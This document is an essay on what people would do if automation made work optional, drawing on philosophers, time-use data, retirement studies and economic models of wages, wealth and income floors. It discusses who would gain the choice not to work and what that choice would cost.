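Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, studied rich people who didn't need to work and found them competing with each other. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he defined leisure as "non-productive consumption of time" and argued that its purpose was to show that a person could afford not to work. Other people saw only part of a gentleman's day, so he needed evidence of his leisure, such as a knowledge of dead languages or fine manners that took years to acquire and earned him nothing. His wife and servants also spent time unproductively to display his wealth.

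Idleness is a sign of wealth only while most people can't afford it. If everyone could stop working, people who wanted to show off would have to do it some other way. Veblen thought spending was already replacing idleness as the main form of display in large towns, where strangers see a person's clothes but not how they pass the day.

Veblen might have suspected the painter of showing off too. He compared a handmade silver spoon with a machine-made one that worked just as well, and argued that people found the handmade one more beautiful largely because it cost more. A hand-painted harbor might gain prestige in the same way once machines made pictures almost free, because it would show that someone had hours to spare. This explains why people might buy or exhibit such pictures, but not why the painter would make them if she kept them all in a cupboard.

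In his satirical pamphlet *The Right to Be Lazy* (1883), Paul Lafargue, Karl Marx's son-in-law, mocked French workers for demanding a right to work. He proposed a three-hour working day, with the rest of the time for leisure and feasting. He would not have expected people to justify how they spent their free time. He welcomed machines as the fulfillment of Aristotle's remark about self-moving tools.

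The British philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped for more strenuous uses of free time. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) he argued for a four-hour day, which would allow every painter to "paint without starving, however excellent his pictures may be". His point was that good pictures often don't sell. A machine does not undermine this hope, since the woman at the harbor already has an income. Russell thought that people in cities mostly watched films and football because work had used up their energy, and he predicted that with more leisure they would take up active pleasures again. He conceded that using leisure well takes education.

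Hannah Arendt, a German-American political thinker, warned in *The Human Condition* (1958) that automation could create "a society of laborers without labor", and added that nothing could be worse. By labor she meant the endless effort of staying alive, whose products people use up almost at once. She distinguished it from work, which makes lasting things such as tables and poems, and from action, which is what people do and say together in public life. She feared that modern people had come to see everything they did as a way of making a living. If machines took over that task, she thought, people would no longer know the activities that make freedom worth having, and would fill their spare time with consumption.

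Arendt has less reason to worry about the painter than about most people, because the painter makes something that could outlast her. But the machine's picture may last just as long. If what matters is that things last, the painter's picture adds little to the world unless it also matters that a person made it.

### How people without jobs spend the day

Russell and Arendt disagreed partly about facts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives some relevant evidence. Interviewers phoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over and asked what they had done the previous day, activity by activity. The table shows average minutes of leisure a day in 2025.

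| Main activity | Employed | Not employed | Aged 65 to 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 119 | 214 | 252 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 32 | 46 | 26 |
| Socializing | 32 | 39 | 33 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 16 | 28 | 29 |
| Reading | 11 | 24 | 28 |
| Sport and exercise | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| Other leisure, including travel | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| All leisure | 250 | 400 | 414 |

People without jobs had two and a half more hours of leisure a day than people with jobs, and spent 95 of those 150 minutes watching television. They read more than twice as much, but this added only 13 minutes. They spent only seven more minutes socializing and four more exercising. Recipients in the OpenResearch cash trial also spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

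These figures support Arendt more than Russell, though differences by education give Russell some support. Among adults aged 25 and over, those with at least a bachelor's degree watched 2.2 hours of television a day, while those who had only finished high school watched 3.4. But graduates are more likely to have jobs, which leave them less time to watch.

People without jobs also have their free time while most of their friends are working, which may matter a great deal. Full-time workers had 167 more minutes of leisure on a weekend day or holiday than on a weekday, and spent 37 of those extra minutes socializing. People without jobs have plenty of free time all week, yet they also socialized more on weekends, for 55 minutes a day compared with 32 on weekdays. The most likely reason is that other people were free. If most adults stopped working, they would probably watch less television and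 see more of each other than people without jobs do today.

People without jobs include students, parents at home, retirees, and sick people, who spend their days in very different ways. Among adults living with a child under six, those without jobs spent 3.3 hours a day on child care as their main activity, compared with 1.7 hours for those with jobs.

According to the Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Prime-Age NILF Men Do All Day?*, men of prime working age who are neither working nor looking for work spend almost seven and a half hours a day on leisure. That is nearly four hours more than working men and over an hour more than jobless men who are looking for work. They spend much less time than working women on caring for others in their household. But some of these men are students, who have good reason not to have a job.

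The American Institute for Boys and Men finds that men who are not in work, education or training average 7.8 hours of leisure a day, compared with 5.5 for women in the same position. The men spend about two hours more a day on video games, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

These men are a poor guide to what everyone would do with an income floor, because many of them are ill, and television and games cost little. A time diary also can't show whether a man who plays games for four hours is mastering something difficult or trying not to think about his life.

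### Volunteering, hobbies and care

Older people who spend some of their free time volunteering tend to have higher wellbeing, and they may not need to do much of it. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers gain in life satisfaction, sense of purpose and health from about one hour a week, with only small further gains beyond two. The gains are larger for people who do a variety of tasks and feel appreciated. Lu (2024), in *Role Engagement in Volunteering*, similarly found that people in Hong Kong aged 55 and over who volunteered at least 50 hours a year, or about an hour a week, had higher wellbeing than those who didn't volunteer.

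*Health benefits and harms of older adult volunteering* (Williams, Maghidman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 182 papers. Sixteen of the 17 papers on mortality linked volunteering to a lower death rate, but healthy and cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer. The review found only five randomized trials, all at high risk of bias, and their results were more mixed. Volunteers walked faster in one trial but not in another, and in a 12-week trial the comparison group's physical health improved more than the volunteers' did. One survey found that volunteers had more falls, perhaps because they went out more.

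Volunteering for an hour or two a week probably does many older people some good, but its effect on how long they live is unknown. Only about one American in 19 volunteered on an average day in 2025.

Chan and colleagues report that older people who have hobbies, belong to clubs or exercise are also less often depressed, and that physical hobbies in particular go with healthier aging. The share of people with a hobby varies widely between countries. Among people aged 50 and over, *Hobby engagement and all-cause and cause-specific mortality risk* puts it at 97% in the Netherlands, 59% in Spain, 55% in the United States and 23% in China. Some of the variation may come from differences in how people understood the question, but it also suggests that free time alone is not enough for people to take up a hobby, and that money, schooling and nearby clubs may matter too.

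Caring for others can improve or harm wellbeing, depending on how much a person does. According to Chan and colleagues, grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren generally have better mental health, while those who are the main carers often have more stress and lower wellbeing. In American and Chinese studies, heavy care strained grandfathers more than grandmothers, perhaps because fewer men had learned to look after children. If people had more free time, more of them could share this work, and fewer would have to do it all day.

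### Does retirement dull the mind?

The evidence on whether retirement leads to cognitive decline is more divided than Chan and colleagues suggest. They treat decline as an established risk and explain it with the idea that people lose mental abilities they don't use.

People whose memory is failing may retire early because of it, so researchers studying how retirement affects the mind look for retirements with another cause, such as a change in pension rules. In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and other European countries, where different pension, tax and disability policies lead people to retire at different ages. They concluded that early retirement substantially lowers the cognitive ability of people in their early 60s.

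Germany raised the early retirement age for women born after 1951 from 60 to 63. Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues used this reform in *Retirement and cognitive abilities* (2026) to study women aged 63 to 67. Each extra year in retirement lowered the women's fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve unfamiliar problems, by about 13% of a standard deviation. It did not reduce their accumulated knowledge or lead to more diagnoses of cognitive disorders, and they were diagnosed less often with high blood pressure, depression and sleep problems. Since their health had improved, the researchers suspect that their scores fell because they used their minds less.

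*Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026) reports a similar effect in the United States before the usual retirement age. When local demand for workers fell, cognitive scores fell too, mainly among men aged 51 to 64. These men had not chosen to retire, so stress or poverty may have contributed.

Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, estimated that retirement improved people's memory for words. They analyzed 7,432 people in 19 countries who were working at the start. At least two years after some of them retired, researchers read each person ten words and asked for them twice, immediately and about five minutes later, for a maximum score of 20. Simple comparisons showed no difference between retirees and workers. When they used state pension ages to separate the effect of retirement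 from people's reasons for retiring, retirees recalled about 1.3 more words, though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4.

Over three years, the loss found in Germany would be almost as large as the gain that Sato and colleagues found. A loss of 13% of a standard deviation a year would come to about 1.2 words over three years on Sato and colleagues' test, where a standard deviation is about 3.2 words. The studies differ in their tests, methods and participants. *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, a systematic review by White, Arp and Coe (2025), found that most studies show no effect or a negative one. A moderate loss for some people is therefore more likely than a gain for everyone, but it is far from certain.

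The effects of retirement may depend on what people do with their time. In Sato and colleagues' data, the gains were larger among women, richer people, healthier people, and those who had exercised before they retired. *Effects of pension eligibility expansion on men's memory decline and dementia probability* reports slower memory decline among men in rural South Africa who became eligible for a pension earlier. A pension there can make a great difference to a poor household. Learning to paint might also help keep a retired person's mind active. Chan and colleagues cite research linking arts activities with better cognitive function in old age, though sharper people may be more likely to take them up.

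None of this shows what would happen to people who stopped working at 30, or never started. Retirees spent decades building skills and friendships at work, and their memory would have declined somewhat with age even if they had kept working. An hour of volunteering may satisfy a 70-year-old who feels she has done her share, but not a 25-year-old with 60 years ahead of her. The effect on education could be greater. Many teenagers study partly to get a good job, and research on retirees cannot show how much teenagers would learn without that reason.

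### Should work end, continue or change?

Post-work writers argue that society should stop organizing life around jobs. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), the American political theorist Kathi Weeks treats the dominance of paid work as a political arrangement that people can refuse. She demands a basic income and shorter hours so that people have time for whatever they want, without having to show that it is good for the family or makes them better workers. Weeks would object to asking whether the painter's mornings achieve anything, because that means judging free time by the standards of a job.

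Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams go further in *Inventing the Future* (2015), calling for full automation, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. David Spencer writes in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) that they see ending work as "the only true post-capitalist position". They would welcome the painting machine, because anyone who wanted a picture could have one and nobody would have to paint for a living.

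Some prominent economists want to preserve jobs instead. According to Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reject a basic income because it does not provide the work they think people need for a full life. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call a basic income defeatist because it accepts job losses that society could prevent by steering technology differently. They point to evidence that people are more satisfied when they feel they contribute something of value to society. These economists would worry that nobody needs the painter's pictures, however much she enjoys making them.

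The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty has a more fundamental objection to post-work thinking. In *Post-work society as an oxymoron* (2022), he argues that people cannot do away with work and should not want to. He defines work broadly, including what people do, paid or unpaid, to meet each other's needs and keep a shared life going. This partly resolves his dispute with Weeks, who objects to the power of jobs over people's lives, not to useful activity. They still disagree if machines can also raise children and nurse the sick, because Deranty's argument gives people a reason to keep doing some of these things themselves. It supports the painter's teaching neighbors' children to draw much more than her painting alone.

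Spencer thinks both camps generalize too much about work. The economists who defend jobs overlook how work can harm people and crowd out the rest of their lives, and they hardly consider using technology to shorten the working week. Post-work writers neglect the many people who find their jobs rewarding and the possibility that machines could improve bad jobs. Spencer wants people to work less and have better jobs. He traces this aim to Marx and the British designer and socialist William Morris, who hoped to turn work into art. Workers would need to control the technology they use to achieve it, because employers seeking profit often choose machines that make jobs worse.

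Spencer also distrusts what workers say about their own jobs. Someone may call a poor job meaningful because she is comparing it with unemployment, and a well-paid lawyer may call a good job pointless because he expected more. Spencer would instead judge jobs by their pay, by how much control and creativity they allow, and by whether they meet people's needs. This is a fair warning about surveys, but his approach lets an outside observer overrule a person who says she likes her work.

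Spencer's proposal suits the painter well if she also has a short, interesting job. She could restore boats for 15 hours a week, with machines doing the sanding, and paint on the other days. But a machine might soon restore boats better and more cheaply than she can. To keep her, the boatyard would have to turn down the cheaper method, and it would lose customers to a yard that used it. Spencer admits that radical change is unlikely. Even if workers owned every boatyard, somebody would have to pay extra for human work or accept a lower income.

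### When a machine can do it better

The Irish philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs but fears that automation will also leave people with less chance to achieve things. An achievement, roughly, is a worthwhile result that a person produces through effort and skill. If a machine finds the cure for a disease and a doctor only approves it, the doctor has achieved very little. The same problem can arise outside paid work, since amateurs also like to discover or make something that matters. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher suggests that people could find achievement in games, which they play for the effort and skill involved, even though the result has no importance outside the game.

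Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs although carrying the ball to the hole would be easier. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a Utopia in which machines meet every need on command. One bored inhabitant decides to build a house by hand, although he could have one by asking. Suits argued that the builder is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works on a problem that computers have already solved. He concluded that games would be all that was left to do, but he also imagined that people might no longer think their lives worth living if they learned that they were playing games.

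Chess gives some reason to be less gloomy. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play each other, even though they know a phone could beat them. But chess players compete with other people and ban computers during games. No such rule protects a commercial illustrator whose clients only want a good picture.

The painter fits Suits's theory only if her aim is to have a good picture of the harbor. Then the brush is an unnecessary obstacle, like a golf club, and she is playing a game. If she wants to look closely at the harbor and work out how the light falls on the water, the machine can't do that for her. Painting is then how she reaches her aim, much as Aristotle thought drawing trained the eye. Many activities are like this, including making friends and learning a language for the pleasure of speaking it.

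In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left to do if technology could solve every practical problem, including those that fill free time today. People now exercise to stay fit and study to learn, but a pill might keep them fit and a device might give them the knowledge directly. Even a painter would not need to train her eye if a treatment could do it overnight.

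Bostrom thinks that several kinds of value would survive. People could still enjoy themselves, become absorbed in beautiful things, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Some purposes would come from other people, or from traditions that require a person to do something herself. If the painter's granddaughter asks for a picture by her grandmother, a better picture from a machine will not do, because she wants one her grandmother made. This gives the painter a reason to finish the picture, but only as long as somebody wants one from her.

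## Who would really have the choice

The harbor painter can spend her mornings painting because she has a guaranteed income. Automation alone would not give her one, because income from the machines goes to their owners, and most people own very little. Who could really choose whether to work depends on who owns the machines and how much power everyone else has over them.

### How income moves from workers to owners

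New technology pushes wages down by replacing workers and up by making their other work more valuable, effects that Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, calls substituting and complementing. Spreadsheets took over an accountant's arithmetic, so firms needed fewer people to add up columns. But spreadsheets also made an hour of her advice more valuable, because she could compare ten plans for a client in the time one used to take.

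In the past, machines have generally complemented workers more than they have replaced them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to explain why. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Owners who kept adding machines therefore pushed wages up and their own returns down.

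This stops once machines can also do manual work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what would happen next. The paper assumes that computers and the robots they control can do every kind of useful work, and that computing power keeps growing. If the computing power needed to replace a bookkeeper for an hour could earn $20 elsewhere, no employer has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than $20 for that hour, however rich the economy gets.

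Owners can keep adding computers, but that ceiling on pay stays the same. Suppose replacing all of a country's workers would take 100 units of computing power, and the country has 100 units. Workers then receive half of all income. When the country has 900 units, workers receive a tenth, even though nobody's pay has fallen. As computing power keeps growing, workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo expects people to keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but the same ceiling applies there, because owners would automate any job that paid more than a machine would cost.

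Automation could take a long time to make work optional. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion brains. The comparison is crude, since software that keeps accounts doesn't need to imitate a whole brain.

#### The same gain for two groups

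Imagine a country of 100 adults who each earn $40,000 a year from work. Forty of them also own the country's machines, which bring each owner another $25,000 a year. A decent life costs $30,000 a year, so even the owners have to work. New machines then double the country's total output, and one of them can do a year of anyone's work for $20,000.

| | Before | After, if wages fall to $20,000 | After, if wages stay at $40,000 |
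|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Labor's share of output | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Machine income of each owner | $25,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Income of a worker who owns nothing | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

In the middle column, every owner can quit, but the other 60 people fall $10,000 short of a decent life even if they work full time, because no employer will pay what they used to earn. Even if wages do not fall, the owners can be the only ones able to quit. In the last column, everyone else needs a job just as much as before. Average income has doubled in both columns.

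Economists disagree about which column is more likely. Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before advanced AI, because otherwise some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. His argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and electricity are scarce too, people in the zone would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. His result is also about total wages, so many workers could still earn less.

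*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates automation at different speeds. When automation takes 20 years to complete, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything, and the economy ends up growing 18% a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation gives way to slower progress, wages collapse but later recover as people build more machines.

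Wages fare better in models based on today's economy. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it replaces labor more easily than any existing estimate implies. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering labor's share. But those estimates come from a period when machines always left important tasks to people, and Restrepo asks what happens when they no longer do.

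Labor's share of American output has already fallen from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). AI probably explains little of this. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said on Patel's podcast that accounting changes may explain much of the fall.

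### Owners and everyone else

The example assumed that 40 people in 100 had an equal stake, which is generous. The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). If all income came from wealth and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, a person in the poorer half would get less than a twentieth of the average income. If the average were $60,000, that would be about $2,800 a year.

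If automation raised the average tenfold, the same share would yield about $28,000. Many people could live decently on that if the cost of a decent life had not risen too. Very fast growth could make work optional even for people with small holdings, but it would not help the roughly one in four Americans who, by Trammell's count, have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Poorer families would probably do worse than this sum suggests because of what they own. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell argues that an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers. Stocks are more likely to gain value, but the richest 10% of households own 88% of the stocks held outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*).

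Today a nurse can save part of her wages and retire with some investments of her own. If wages became tiny next to the income from machines, she could never catch up with someone who inherited a stake in them, and people's prospects would depend mostly on what their parents owned. Trammell expects this gap to keep growing, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. That prediction depends on governments not taxing the gains and heirs not squandering them.

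### People who lose their jobs and people who keep them

Automation will not reach every occupation at once. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do can earn large temporary premiums, because the rest of the economy needs more of their work. Their pay drops suddenly once machines can do the last task that made them scarce. If machines can already do the work but there is too little computing power to run enough of them, wages adjust gradually.

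Who can choose to stop working could depend on the order in which jobs are automated. Suppose an electrician and a translator both earn $60,000. Software takes over translation, and the translator finds shop work at $30,000, while the electrician now earns $100,000 wiring data centers. If robots take over wiring ten years later, the electrician may have saved enough to stop working, but the translator will have had ten years of low pay and no chance to save.

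Telephone operators show how this can happen without mass unemployment. American phone companies gradually automated the operators' work between about 1920 and 1940, and Imas notes that many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, found that young women who entered the workforce after the change did about as well as those who entered before it, because other jobs such as secretarial work grew. Most of the harm fell on the women already working at the switchboards. The white-collar shortfall of 2026 has mostly come from employers not hiring, which puts more of the burden on people who have not yet started work.

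Compensating people who lose their jobs to automation is politically awkward. Patel asked whether voters would accept a $200,000 check for a laid-off engineer at Meta while millions of people worked for much less. He also raised the possibility that AI might be just cheap enough to replace people without creating enough new wealth to compensate them. Trammell thinks this could happen only in a narrow range of cases, because technology that automated so many jobs would probably make the economy grow very fast.

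### Women, men and the work that remains

Machines may end paid work long before they can care for a toddler or a confused elderly parent. The International Labour Organization estimated in *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (2018) that women do about three quarters of the world's unpaid care work.

In a hypothetical couple, both partners have 40-hour jobs, but the woman also does 30 hours of unpaid work a week and the man does 10, so she does 58% of their total work. If an income floor let them both quit and nothing changed at home, she would do 75% of the work that remained. They could each do 20 hours instead, but the evidence suggests men may not take on more. Jobless men in the United States spend less time caring for their household than working women do, and the OpenResearch cash payments hardly changed how couples divided the work.

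Care also affects how much people own. In *Children and Gender Inequality* (2019), Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Søgaard found that having children lowered Danish women's earnings by about 20% relative to men's in the long run. Lower earnings leave less to save, so many women would enter an automated economy owning less. An equal cash payment to everyone would not give women more time, but they would gain the most time if machines took over the dull parts of care, such as laundry and night-time monitoring.

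### Countries that collect the gains and countries that don't

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years. Trammell attributes this to labor that local firms had not used productively. A country could import sewing machines, hire farm workers to run them and export shirts. If robots can sew shirts anywhere, companies have little reason to go where wages are low, and poor countries lose their main way of catching up.

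A call center worker in Manila and one in Ohio might lose their jobs to the same American software. The US government could tax the software company and use the money to support the worker in Ohio. The Philippine government would have much less to tax, and nobody abroad is obliged to support the worker in Manila.

Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states, which are attracting data centers because they have plenty of energy. But Trammell estimates that the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and foreign investors often own the resources in poor countries. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign owner of AI ends up buying a country's entire stock of capital. This result is extreme because the model has no foreign trade, so the owner can spend the profits only inside the country.

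Poorer countries would do much better if AI turned out to be like electricity. Most of the value of electric light goes to the people who use it, and power companies collect only a small part. Imas contrasts this with social media, where the platforms kept much of the gain. He thinks freely available models that lag the best ones by six to nine months could spread the benefits widely, and points out that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Cheap AI could make Nigerian clinics and schools much better, but it would not replace the wages that Nigerians lost to it, so they would still need some other income before work became optional.

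### Things that machines cannot make more of

Even if everyone had the same income, not everyone could live on the harbor. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist and journalist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if their supply is fixed or they lose value when too many people have them, such as a quiet beach, a place at the most selective university or a job at the top of an organization. Automation can produce more washing machines, but it can't give everyone the best view in town. "If everyone stands on tiptoe," Hirsch wrote, "no one sees better." He thought people would spend more on positional goods as they grew richer, and that much of the effort would be wasted.

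Competition for scarce housing could draw people back to work. Suppose a town has 100 adults, each living on $40,000 a year without a job, and ten harbor houses that each rent for $15,000 a year. One tenant takes a job paying $10,000 so that she can outbid a rival. The rival does the same, and so do the others who want a house. Rents could rise to $25,000 with the same ten people in the houses. They would all be working more, and only the landlord would be better off.

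Unequal incomes change the result. If ten machine owners who each make $200,000 a year also want the houses, they can easily pay $60,000. A job that pays $10,000 then no longer gives anyone else a chance at a house, so nobody has a reason to take one for a harbor view. People would work to compete for positional goods mainly where jobs still paid enough to affect who got them.

Research on status suggests that many people would join in. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at a Harvard school whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. Far fewer made this kind of choice about vacation time, so people seem to compete less over free time than over money. These choices were hypothetical, though, and someone who chose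 to be ahead might not work an extra 20 hours a week to stay ahead of a neighbor. The Shakopee Mdewakanton had a million dollars a year each and presumably still cared about status, yet few of them seem to have had jobs.

Scarcity could also create work for sellers. Imas ran an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more when a person had made it than when AI had, but the price of the human-made print fell a great deal once 500 copies existed. Buyers apparently wanted a connection with one artist. If so, the harbor painter might find a customer even though a machine paints better.

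Imas thinks many jobs could survive for this reason, including those of doctors who deliver a diagnosis in person. Trammell is more doubtful. A medieval Mongolian who foresaw that machines would supply transport and food might have predicted that people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending.

### Living on someone else's money

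Dependence means relying for one's living on a party that could withdraw support and that one cannot easily leave. An employee with three other job offers relies on her employer but is not dependent, because she can leave. A landlord is not dependent on his tenants either, because he owns the building and can find new ones. Dependence takes away the power to say no, and that power is the main reason for wanting an income floor. Chan and colleagues describe two groups who live decently while dependent.

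#### Citizens of the Gulf states

In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. These jobs were well paid and undemanding, and the people who held them reported high wellbeing. Young citizens often chose to stay unemployed until a public sector job came up. Foreigners did much of the other work and could not expect the same treatment.

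The system depended on oil revenue. When oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private companies. Chan and colleagues report that this went badly, partly because citizens would not accept the wages companies offered and many lacked the skills companies wanted. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often restricted public life further and became more repressive.

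Dependence did not cause all of this. The Gulf monarchies tolerated little opposition before 2014, and a democratic government that cut subsidies would probably lose votes rather than jail its critics. Citizens also still had far more than most people in the world. But the case shows that a comfortable arrangement can leave people with worse alternatives while it lasts. Someone who has spent 20 years in an undemanding ministry job has less to offer an employer when the ministry closes, and surveys of how happy people are at the ministry will not detect this.

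#### Financially dependent spouses

A person whose husband or wife earns all the money may live very well. Chan and colleagues cite an American study which found that women with jobs were more likely than women without jobs to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. A woman's job had no comparable effect on whether her husband left. Her own wage therefore seems to matter most when the marriage is unhappy. Men who depend entirely on their partners' income also report more psychological discomfort than men who contribute about half of the household income.

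Financial dependence on a spouse can last beyond the marriage. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Even women who have jobs by then often have lower wages and smaller savings because of earlier years out of work. Some of the gap may reflect other differences, such as who earned more to begin with.

An income floor would resemble a wife's dependence on her husband in one way, since people who gave up their careers would struggle to return if the payments stopped. But a floor paid to each adult separately would also give a dependent wife money of her own, and so a way to leave the marriage. Researchers who studied income experiments in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s first reported that the payments led more couples to separate, but a later reanalysis disputed this. The woman would then depend on a government instead of her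 husband. A government usually has to change a law to stop the payments, whereas a husband can change his mind overnight, but a country is also much harder to leave than a husband.

### When nobody needs your labor

Workers have often won concessions because they could stop working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in an economy run by advanced AI "we would not be missed". A strike by drivers costs a company little if its trucks can drive themselves.

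The same worry applies to governments. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread partly because industry gathered workers together and gave them the power to threaten the rich. If machines remove that power, democracy might weaken. Trammell also mentions that a state with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support. Governments also rely on taxes from workers, and in *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect AI to erode this revenue. A government that got most of its money from a few technology companies might listen to them more than to voters, which is part of what Susskind calls the problem of power.

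Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments already depend little on their citizens' labor. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that institutions that already work can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens' labor. The test is incomplete, though, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks.

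Critics of the pessimists point out that labor is not the only source of protection. Retirees cannot strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions because retirees vote. Courts protect the property of children and heirs who have never worked. This is a good but limited reply, because retirees have working children who expect pensions of their own, and voters tend to see a pension as earned.

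Trammell argues that sharing income should become easier in some ways. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily in case they work less, but taxes do not make robots work less. Voters may also feel that people deserve inherited machines less than a salary. But owners can build the next factory in another country. Trammell thinks that this would be easier than it is now, because a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce, and that countries would have to agree on taxes to prevent it.

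Ownership would protect people more directly than a payment that each new parliament could cut, because shareholders receive dividends by right and can sell their shares. At present, ownership would protect only a minority, since few people own much. Spreading it more widely is a matter of policy, and would be easier while workers can still strike.

Trammell also suggests that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, which advanced technology could increase. That seems a poor foundation for a free society, because any government would try hard to remove such a threat and most citizens would want it to succeed.

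Votes and laws also depend on people. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, police and officials would refuse an order to keep him there. If those jobs were automated, machines built to obey would carry out the order.

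## What a society without the need to work would have to provide

People would have little bargaining power once employers and governments no longer needed their labor, so they would do well to set up the institutions they will rely on before then. Susskind divides the task into three problems: distribution, or how to share income when wages no longer do so; contribution, or how people can add to shared resources when few of them earn a wage or pay tax on one; and meaning, or where people who got a sense of direction from their jobs will find it instead. Susskind adds a fourth problem, the growing political power of large technology companies.

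People would need an income that nobody can easily withdraw, because sharing income helps only while the sharing lasts. They would also need access to worthwhile activity, because cash alone did little for the Rohingya refugees' mental health. They would need a respected place in society that does not depend on having a job. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, even though their income hardly rose, apparently because nobody expected them to work any longer.

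Finally, society would have to fairly distribute the choice not to work. If only the owners of machines, only men, or only Americans could stop working, most people would be no freer than before.

### What an income floor costs

The income floor costs *p* × *a* as a share of GDP, where *p* is the yearly payment to each adult as a share of GDP per head and *a* is the share of the population who are adults. In the United States, where adults are 78% of the population, a payment of 15% of GDP per head would cost 0.15 × 0.78, or about 12% of GDP. A public investment fund could cover this without new taxes, but it would have to be very large.

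| Payment to each adult, as a share of GDP per head | Rough value in the United States | Yearly cost | Fund needed if it pays out 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $13,500 | 12% of GDP | 3 times GDP |
| 50% | $45,000 | 39% of GDP | 10 times GDP |

The smaller payment is below the official American poverty line for a person living alone, so it would not make work optional today. American governments now collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes. Adding 12 percentage points would bring that share close to Germany's. Adding 39 points instead would bring it to almost two thirds, far above the share in any rich country.

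Defenders of an income floor rightly reply that its gross cost is misleading because many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received. However, the higher tax rates would still affect how much people work. Replacing existing benefits would save money, but the average American retiree already gets about $24,000 a year from Social Security and would lose heavily from the switch.

Growth is a better answer to the objection about cost. If machines tripled GDP per head, a payment of 15% of that would be worth about $40,000 and still cost 12% of GDP. The payment would be enough to live on, provided the cost of a decent life had not tripled too.

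Income other than wages is about 47% of American output today, so a tax on that income alone would have to be 83% to pay for the larger floor. If automation raised that share to 80%, a 49% tax would be enough. A generous floor therefore becomes affordable only after much of the automation has happened, but people who lose their jobs early need help before then.

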